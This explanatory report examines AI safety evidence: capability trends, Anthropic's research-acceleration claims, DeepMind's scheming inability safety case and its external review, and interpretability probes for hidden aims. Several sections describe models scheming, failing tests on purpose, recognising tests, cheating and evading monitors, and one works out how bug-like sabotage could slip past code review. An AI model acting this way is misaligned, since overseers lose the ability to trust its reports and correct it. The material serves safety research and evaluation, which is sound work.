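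Part of the difficulty is that models would soon outgrow even much longer tasks. Suppose the best model can do half of the tasks that take a person 24 hours, and that this horizon keeps doubling every four months. In just over a year, models could do half of the tasks that are ten times as long. Each of those tasks would take a person 240 hours, or six working weeks, and METR would need several people to attempt it.

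The new tests include some that computers can't score. Newsroom America reports that in one, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So models can't yet write good replacements for the tests they have outgrown.

### Safety claims built on the trend

METR has used capability trends such as the time horizon to support claims about models that don't exist yet. Its assessments for OpenAI covered the dangers that models might automate AI research or might copy themselves and operate outside anyone's control. After studying GPT-5, METR concluded that slightly more advanced models were very unlikely to reach even the precursors of these dangers without a dramatic break in the trend. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model METR added to its chart in November 2025, updated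 this assessment to cover the next six months.

A forecast limited to six months is a much more careful claim than "the model is safe", but it depends on which trend the forecaster extends. The time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.9 in six months if it doubled every 196 days, METR's (2026) estimate of the long-run rate, and by about 2.8 if it doubled every four months. The six months ended in May 2026, the month METR warned readers about measurements above 16 hours.

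A time horizon also doesn't measure what a model would try to do. METR said it had not assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was aligned, meaning whether the model's aims matched its developers'. A model might also fail tests on purpose, which would make its horizon look shorter. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely but found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

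Horizons may overstate how much models can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the matching model and 41 times as long as Google's.

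Some of this gap may come from how Naam converted benchmark scores into horizons, or from internal tasks that were impossible to complete. Naam addresses both objections. Overestimating a model errs on the side of caution in a safety claim, but it could also lead people to dismiss later warnings based on the same measure.

### Asking the staff

Staff who use a model every day can judge its work on tasks that no automatic test covers. Anthropic therefore surveyed its staff about how they used its models and cited the results in its February 2026 risk report. The company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models.

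METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

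METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The conclusion was probably true even though it was based on a weak measure, much like OpenAI's conclusion about o3 and biological weapons.

In this case the safety claim stayed the same, but the reviewer replaced the evidence for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also points out that the claim did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic's newest models posed this risk would have needed a separate argument.

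### Measuring research inside the company

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

This estimate is closer to the needed claim than a test score is, because it concerns real research. However, the models that did the rating come from the same company as the model being assessed, and could share its blind spots about what counts as leading a project. The estimate also measures the share of work, not the speed of progress. Even if Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at the old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI can also speed up the work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

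METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly. METR had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

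In February Anthropic argued that its models could not automate research, and by November the dispute was over how much they had accelerated it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and thought the company had already crossed it. Later that month, Naam wrote that Anthropic expected to soon reach the point where AI doubles its pace of progress. These two descriptions could lead to different decisions about safeguards, and the data fit either one, since METR's interval includes values well below and well above a doubling.

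Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

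### TasteVal

A test can avoid relying on company data if it compares models directly with researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for experimental "taste", the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

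Each expert or model proposed experiments to a separate AI coding agent, which wrote the programs and reported the results. They all used the same agent, so programming skill made little difference. Each run could use one specialised processor for up to 40 hours. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human baseline.

A computer program scored the results. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much processor time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, may have been no more efficient than the best experts, because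 its interval included 1.

The trend depends heavily on the choice of measure. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months (16-fold a year). But their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of processor time, have doubled only every 14.6 months (about 1.8-fold a year), with no sign of acceleration. Both results come from the same runs, so a company could accurately quote whichever one suited it, the first to sound alarming or the second to sound reassuring.

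Jaffe and Sherburn report both, and say they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers. Many important research questions have neither. TasteVal also does not cover choosing what to study, because the tasks supply the problem.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish, and finds that the AI proposals fall well short of them. The models were better at finding promising directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. However, this test rewards agreement with human researchers, so an original and correct idea could score badly. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has a similar limit. Its 92 pairs of safety research proposals are labelled according to researchers' preferences, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time. A model with better judgement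 than the researchers might not score any higher.

No company's safety claim relies on TasteVal the way Anthropic's February claim relied on its survey. Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal result into an existing forecasting model, and the model's probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the eight tasks represent research at leading companies and that the recent trend will continue. TasteVal measures one skill, so it supports this forecast only if both assumptions hold.

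### Hacking tests

Hacking tests come closer than biology tests to the harm they are meant to predict, because a model that breaks into a test system has carried out a real attack on a computer, even if nobody gets hurt. In 2025, however, companies still didn't say what result would count as dangerous. OpenAI said its models had not done well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been high enough.

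Anthropic ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Claude Opus 4 after tests that included three simulated networks. It reported only that the model generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already completed two of the three.

By mid-2026 the public tests had stopped being useful for the best models. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) that his company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. His team had dismissed those tests as "totally saturated" by late 2025. Developers can no longer use them to argue that their best models couldn't break into a well-defended company. Solving them all does not show that a model could, either, because many were scripted puzzles or searches for old software flaws.

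The US government planned to replace the tests that models had outgrown with secret ones. Constantin reports that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data and away from attackers, but it also prevents customers and outside researchers from checking whether a good result supports the claims based on it.

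Companies have moved towards control arguments, as they did in biology. Anthropic says in its announcement of its November models that Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that cybersecurity organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. The safety claim therefore depends on how well the safeguards work and how carefully Anthropic checks applicants, and capture-the-flag scores don't measure either.

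Better tests can also be too dangerous to run. A realistic hacking test gives a capable model tools and a network to attack, and a mistake in isolating that network could expose real systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, paused its riskiest cyber tests for safety after an incident, which reduced what it could learn about new models. If a developer says that the institute found no serious hacking risk, it should also say whether the institute could run its riskiest tests.

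## Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

Scheming means that an AI model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that can hack or do research could also use those abilities to scheme. For example, a model that writes code for its developer might weaken the software that monitors it while appearing to do its job. The developer needs to be able to claim that its model will not do severe harm in this way.

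This claim is hard to test directly because a competent schemer would behave well whenever it thought someone was checking. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. This is an inability argument, one of the four types that Clymer and colleagues describe. It does not require DeepMind to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be harder.

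### The argument in seven steps

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, sets out the argument and criticises it in detail.

1. Ordinary oversight at work stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm.
2. The developer will oversee the model at least as closely as it oversees its staff, and the oversight will work at least as well.
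3. A misaligned model would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people.
4. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings, can use them, and looks for more.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on tests of stealth, so it lacks the stealth it would need.
6. It fails tests of situational awareness, so it lacks the awareness it would need.
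7. Either gap is enough, so the model could not do severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The argument is stronger than a chain of seven steps because it reaches its conclusion by two separate routes, and a critic has to refute both. The first route uses steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 and doesn't depend on awareness. The second uses steps 4 and 6 and doesn't depend on stealth or oversight.

### What the tests showed

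DeepMind wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests check, for example, whether a model can hide that it broke a rule, get past a monitor or steer a person's decision without the person noticing. The awareness tests check whether it can work out how its environment restricts it and get around the restriction.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests, but in one test current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. DeepMind had only a few people to compare the model with, and warned readers to take those people's scores "with a pinch of salt".

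Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gave results for the next model, which solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. (The report mentions five stealth tests, but its summary counts four.) With only four challenges, one success would be compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 81%, even if the challenges were a random sample of all the stealthy things a model might try.

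The external reviewers judged how strongly the tests supported each part of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | moderate |
| The model does worse than people on them | moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled people | weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | weak |
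| The model fails them | moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness | weak |

The support is weakest for the most important claims. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model could fail all nine because it is bad at using tools or gives up too easily.

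A model could fail the awareness tests on purpose, a possibility DeepMind acknowledged but did not rule out. Because a model needs some awareness of its situation to recognise a test and fail it deliberately, the tests are least reliable for the models that would worry DeepMind most. The tests also measure only behaviour, whereas DeepMind's claim is about what the model is able to do. DeepMind offered no evidence from inside the model.

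### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months assessing the argument. They praised its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and considered DeepMind unusually open about the argument's possible flaws. They judged it as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had done so or had written it only as a research exercise.

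The reviewers' first complaint is that DeepMind never defines "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from one incident. The choice of threshold matters because a model that could not threaten humanity might still be able to cost many people a lot of money.

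DeepMind also did not describe the system its claim covered. "Internal deployment" might mean use by DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers described a typical deployed system themselves, listing eleven components such as memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers. DeepMind tested only one of them, the language model. The other components can make up for what the model lacks. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running may not need to if its instructions and stored notes from earlier sessions contain that information.

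The weakest premise is about oversight. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" to support it, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. The comparison may fail in several ways, some of which DeepMind listed itself. A model can work faster than a person, have more chances to do harm and produce more code than anyone can review. Its developer may also save money by watching it less.

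DeepMind explained part of its thinking before the review began and could later comment on a draft. The claim in the diagram is that the model could not do severe harm even if misaligned, which is much broader than a claim about scheming. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind chose this broad wording because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This assumption makes the case depend even more on the premise with the least evidence. It also makes the case look partly like a control argument, for which DeepMind would need to show how well its oversight works.

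DeepMind argued that its model's safety could be inferred from test scores, and it disclosed many of the doubts about this inference. But it kept the conclusion without resolving those doubts or explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Do accidents refute the argument?

The reviewers offer two counterexamples to the premise about oversight. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and, by the reviewers' figure, cost the UK alone at least $2 billion. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, and the reviewers conclude that access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the damage.

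Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's was above the threshold, and it refutes the sentence in DeepMind's diagram that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". But DeepMind's argument depends on a narrower premise, about people who intend harm and try to hide it. One accident among a vast number of changes doesn't show that someone trying to get a harmful change through would succeed. If a company's checks stopped 999 of every 1,000 harmful changes, accidents would still happen now and then, but a saboteur with a single attempt would nearly always fail.

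But a saboteur may get more than one attempt. Colleagues who find a bug usually assume it was a mistake, so someone whose sabotage looks like ordinary bugs could keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the same checks, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that writes code all day would reach 1,000 attempts much sooner than a person. The accidents therefore don't refute the premise DeepMind needs, but they suggest that a model might succeed at sabotage with much less stealth than the most skilled people have.

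A case of deliberate concealment would be better evidence, and the reviewers mention one only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader hid unauthorised positions behind fictitious trades. DeepMind could reply that this trader was unusually skilled at concealment, but no example could contradict the premise if everyone who succeeds counts as unusually skilled.

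None of these cases affects the part of the argument based on situational awareness, since the people involved all knew where they worked. The objections to that part are that the tests are narrow and that a deployed system can supply the model with information.

### Putting a number on confidence

DeepMind's paper uses "almost certainly incapable" in one place and "could not" in another, which express different levels of confidence. A developer might be clearer by separating the claim from the confidence in it, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, the claim is "sunny" and the confidence is 95%. A claim can also contain a probability, for example that the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is below 1%. A developer can often justify more confidence in a modest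 claim like this than in a claim of no risk.

Barrett and colleagues applied two methods of combining confidence to a fragment of an inability argument about hacking. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. The product method multiplies the confidence in each component, as if the doubts were independent. The other method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, which gives the worst case.

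| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

To be 95% confident overall, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard, especially for judgements about future events. They also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily correct.

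DeepMind's argument has an advantage because only one of its two routes has to hold. Suppose, for example, that we are 95% sure that severe harm requires stealth, 95% sure that the tests show Gemini lacks it, and equally sure of the two matching claims about awareness. Each route has about a 10% chance of failing. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both fail is only about 1%.

The two sets of tests are not independent, because a model that underperformed on purpose could undermine both at once. If there is a 3% chance that the model has both abilities and hid them this way, the argument has at least a 3% chance of failing, however good the rest of it is. The two protection systems at Sizewell B posed the same problem.

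Barrett also led the external review of DeepMind's case. The review team described the strength of the evidence in words rather than numbers because it considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too similar to one another.

### Starting from the hazard

Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases more broadly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they say that AI researchers borrowed the term from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power but left out much of the method. In those industries, engineers first identify what could go wrong. They remove the hazard or reduce its risk during design, record the remaining risk, and update the safety case until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly cover the moment of deployment, when developers conclude that a system is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues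 point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they don't crash in tests.

For scheming, this would mean checking during training whether the methods reward deception, and changing them if they do. The developer would then test the model before release and monitor it in use. If the tests turned out to be weak, the developer would still have some other reason to think the model was safe.

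The complaint is only partly fair to DeepMind, which did start with three ways a model might cause harm: by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. But the external reviewers did their own hazard analysis and found routes to harm that need neither stealth nor awareness. For example, an engineer might give a coding model too much access and approve a harmful change without understanding it. A misaligned model could also weaken the tools that DeepMind will use to check its successor, and a test of one model at one moment would miss the harm, which might appear only months later.

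Starting from hazards shows where evidence is missing but doesn't supply it. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But any measured rate of scheming also comes from tests, and it is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

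DeepMind's case includes measurements of the model but almost nothing about how the company trained it or governs its use, whereas aviation certifiers have detailed evidence about the development process but no measured failure rate. British nuclear inspectors ask for both kinds of evidence, which seems a sensible standard for a model that might do severe harm.

### The Nimrod safety case

Even a safety case that covers a system's hazards can fail if the people writing it assume the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been judged safe in a safety case completed the year before.

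Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which reported in 2009. According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the original manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. They left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

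*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. Haddon-Cave calls such documents "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they are written to argue that a system is safe instead of to examine how it might be unsafe.

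DeepMind's case is far better than this. DeepMind looked for flaws in its own argument and published them, so outsiders could examine them. But in both cases, the researchers reached a reassuring conclusion while important doubts were still open, and listing a doubt doesn't reduce the risk.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended calling them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that they are managing risk and not assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

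### Safety cases or risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries that the same thing will happen in AI. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will bias how they think about its safety. He expects the bias to be worse if the company intends to release the model anyway, because the safety case then only affects how good the company looks. He would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and staff views. Independent experts would review it and say whether the company's redactions hid anything important. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are fairly close to this.

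The main objection to a risk report is that it shifts the burden of proof. A developer who has to make a safety case and can't should not go ahead. If the developer only has to report evidence, and the evidence is thin, people may conclude that there is no strong sign of danger and let the developer continue. The developer can also avoid looking for evidence of danger.

Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers. But he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and he doubts that finding a safety case poor would alarm anyone enough to act. He would still let developers include a safety case in a risk report, where others could criticise it.

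Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases, which engineers call "paper safety". For a good one, developers collect evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants. They are right that the two sides agree on more than their different terms suggest. But they don't address his point about incentives, because a better method won't help if the company ignores the result. EDF and AREVA changed the UK EPR's design because a regulator could refuse to approve it, whereas DeepMind's reviewers could only publish their criticisms.

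### When the model improves

An inability argument holds only for a limited time, and DeepMind applied this one only to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over about four months. The argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, but developers work to improve some of them because a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful. The same abilities would help it scheme. The external reviewers therefore want the results that would invalidate a safety case to be specified in advance.

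When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it repeated the claim that severe harm would require both stealth and awareness, and concluded that the model had not reached its warning levels for misalignment. It also said it had not yet tied these tests to explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 described the levels as exploratory and for illustration only. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on a later model, reports that Google, without publishing details, found gains in this area but judged the model too inconsistent to qualify.

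Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) changed the rules in April 2026. A model below all the levels is still acceptable on an inability argument, because it should lack the abilities needed for serious harm. Once a model reaches the level for stealth and awareness, Google can instead show either that safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. These requirements apply to external releases and high-risk internal use.

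Both options address the original harm, so this isn't drift. But the second requires evidence about what a model would choose to do, which is even harder to get than evidence about what it can do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a more adversarial automated tester. Gemini 3 models also showed more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test and then typically behaved more safely, so the measured rates may be too low.

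Greenblatt argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that it would be hard to use known methods to gather enough evidence to rule out scheming. Under its framework, Google promises a safety case for models that reach "critical" levels, but the level for stealth and awareness is a lower, "tracked" level, which requires only an assessment of the remaining risk. Google could therefore publish a less detailed argument for a model that might be able to scheme than DeepMind published for a model it said could not.

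## Interpretability as evidence about hidden aims

Once a model can scheme, its developer has to either rely on safeguards or argue that the model would not try. The second option requires the claim that the model has no hidden aim. Behavioural tests are poor evidence for this, since a competent schemer would pass them on purpose.

Suppose we think, before testing, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim. A model without one passes every test. If *q* is the chance that a model with one also passes every test, then the chance of a hidden aim after a clean record is

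0.05*q* / (0.05*q* + 0.95).

| Chance that a model with a hidden aim passes every test (*q*) | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

Engineers could get better evidence about reactor software by running more tests. When testing for hidden aims, more tests help only if the model might slip up in one of them. A model that has hidden aims but recognises every test produces the same results as a model without them, so the estimate stays at 5% after 10,000 tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that better elicitation doesn't remove this problem. They accept that behavioural tests are enough for other claims, such as the claim that a model has a certain ability.

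Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, use this as their main example of what such methods can do. They add that the pattern might have contained something else whose removal caused the misbehaviour, though they doubt it.

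The researchers used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A network turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. If a hidden aim affects a model's activations even when the model behaves well, someone who can read them could distinguish it from a model without that aim.

### Saliency maps

An earlier interpretability tool, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. In the simplest kind, the value for each pixel *x* is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, the rate at which the score *S* for the chosen class changes as the pixel changes. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, so the method seemed to work if the classifier labeled an image "bird" and the map highlighted the bird.

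Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. The maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training.

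In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would have looked like a reasonable explanation to anyone who didn't know the labels were shuffled. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests.

Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. A black background pixel has the value zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are. The shape of the digit therefore shows up even in a network with random weights.

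*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. It uses images with several objects, where the researchers knew which object determined the label, and finds that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. But it agrees that a method is no use for explaining a model if its output doesn't depend on that model. The same check applies to a tool for finding hidden aims, whose results should differ between models with and without a hidden aim.

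### Probes, sparse autoencoders and text

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. Researchers collect responses that they have labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations *a* for each, and fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*w* · *a* + *b*

is high for the deceptive ones. They then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. An alarm supports the claim that the activity during this response resembles the activity during the labelled examples. Whether the model is deceiving anyone depends on how well those examples represent real deception.

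Probes can detect things that a model's output doesn't show. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which a probe tracked a model's inclination to refuse a request. It dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions *d* and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

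*a* ≈ *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …, with most of the *f* values equal to zero.

Researchers name each dictionary entry by looking at which texts activate it. They can then claim that a concept was active during a response, and they may find concepts nobody thought to look for. But they can't claim that the model lacks a concept just because it is missing from the dictionary. The sum of the active entries never matches the model's activations exactly, and Nanda and colleagues report that larger autoencoders find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones.

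The newest of the three tools turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

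Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods. This was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description might include a false detail and still be good enough for rebuilding the activations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects that the describing model can make up the thoughts it is supposed to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which words. The method therefore supports a claim that a thought was probably present, preferably with confirmation from another tool, but the lack of any description mentioning a thought is much weaker evidence that it was absent.

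### What happens to a good probe at scale

Seth and Sankarapu also report a study in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%, in realistic scenarios where the model had something to conceal. Suppose a developer runs such a probe on a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches at least 95 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, or about 10,000, so fewer than one in 100 flagged responses is deceptive.

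| Deceptive responses per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 | about 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

A probe this accurate would do well on a test set in which half the responses are deceptive. A model that deceives people only when it has a lot to gain would be in one of the bottom rows.

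The total number of alarms doesn't reveal such a model either. An honest model would set off about 10,000 false alarms per million responses, and that number would typically vary by about 100 in either direction by chance. The model with 100 deceptive responses would set off about 10,094 alarms, which is within that variation.

Reviewing all 10,094 alarms at five minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks. A second detector with the same accuracy would cut the list to about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Like the two protection systems at Sizewell B, the detectors might fail on the same cases, particularly if both were trained on the same examples.

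The detection rate may also be much lower on other kinds of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use tools and work under pressure. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive case would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97.9% of the time. This is within the earlier study's range of 0.96 to 0.999, so the two sets of probes look equally good on this measure. But with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the *AgentDecept* probe caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 2% it caught 56.8%.

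Those false-alarm rates are for single turns, and an agent's run can have many. If turns were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at the stricter setting.

The probe was at a disadvantage because the agents were Gemini models, while the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash processing a replay of their transcripts. A probe on the deceiving model itself might catch more. Still, a developer who reports an AUROC without the detection rate at a usable threshold omits the most important number for a monitor.

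### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden aim into a model and asked teams of researchers, who didn't know what it was, to find it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team that had no access to the data.

This comparison doesn't show how much interpretability added, because the weaker team also lacked the data. The data was a big advantage because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a small fraction of it consisted of the obviously suspicious documents used to train the hidden aim into the model, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. They still call the game great work, and they count the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. Isolating the effect of the tools would require giving two sets of teams the same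 data and giving the tools to only one set.

Later work removes part of this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. The agents did better with the activity-to-text tool than with the alternatives. They could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data, so searching that data can't explain those successes.

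In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons, the basic units of a network, instead of a trained dictionary. Comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking, most of which appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who scored only the model's answers could easily have claimed that the knowledge was gone.

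### Planted aims and aims that arise in training

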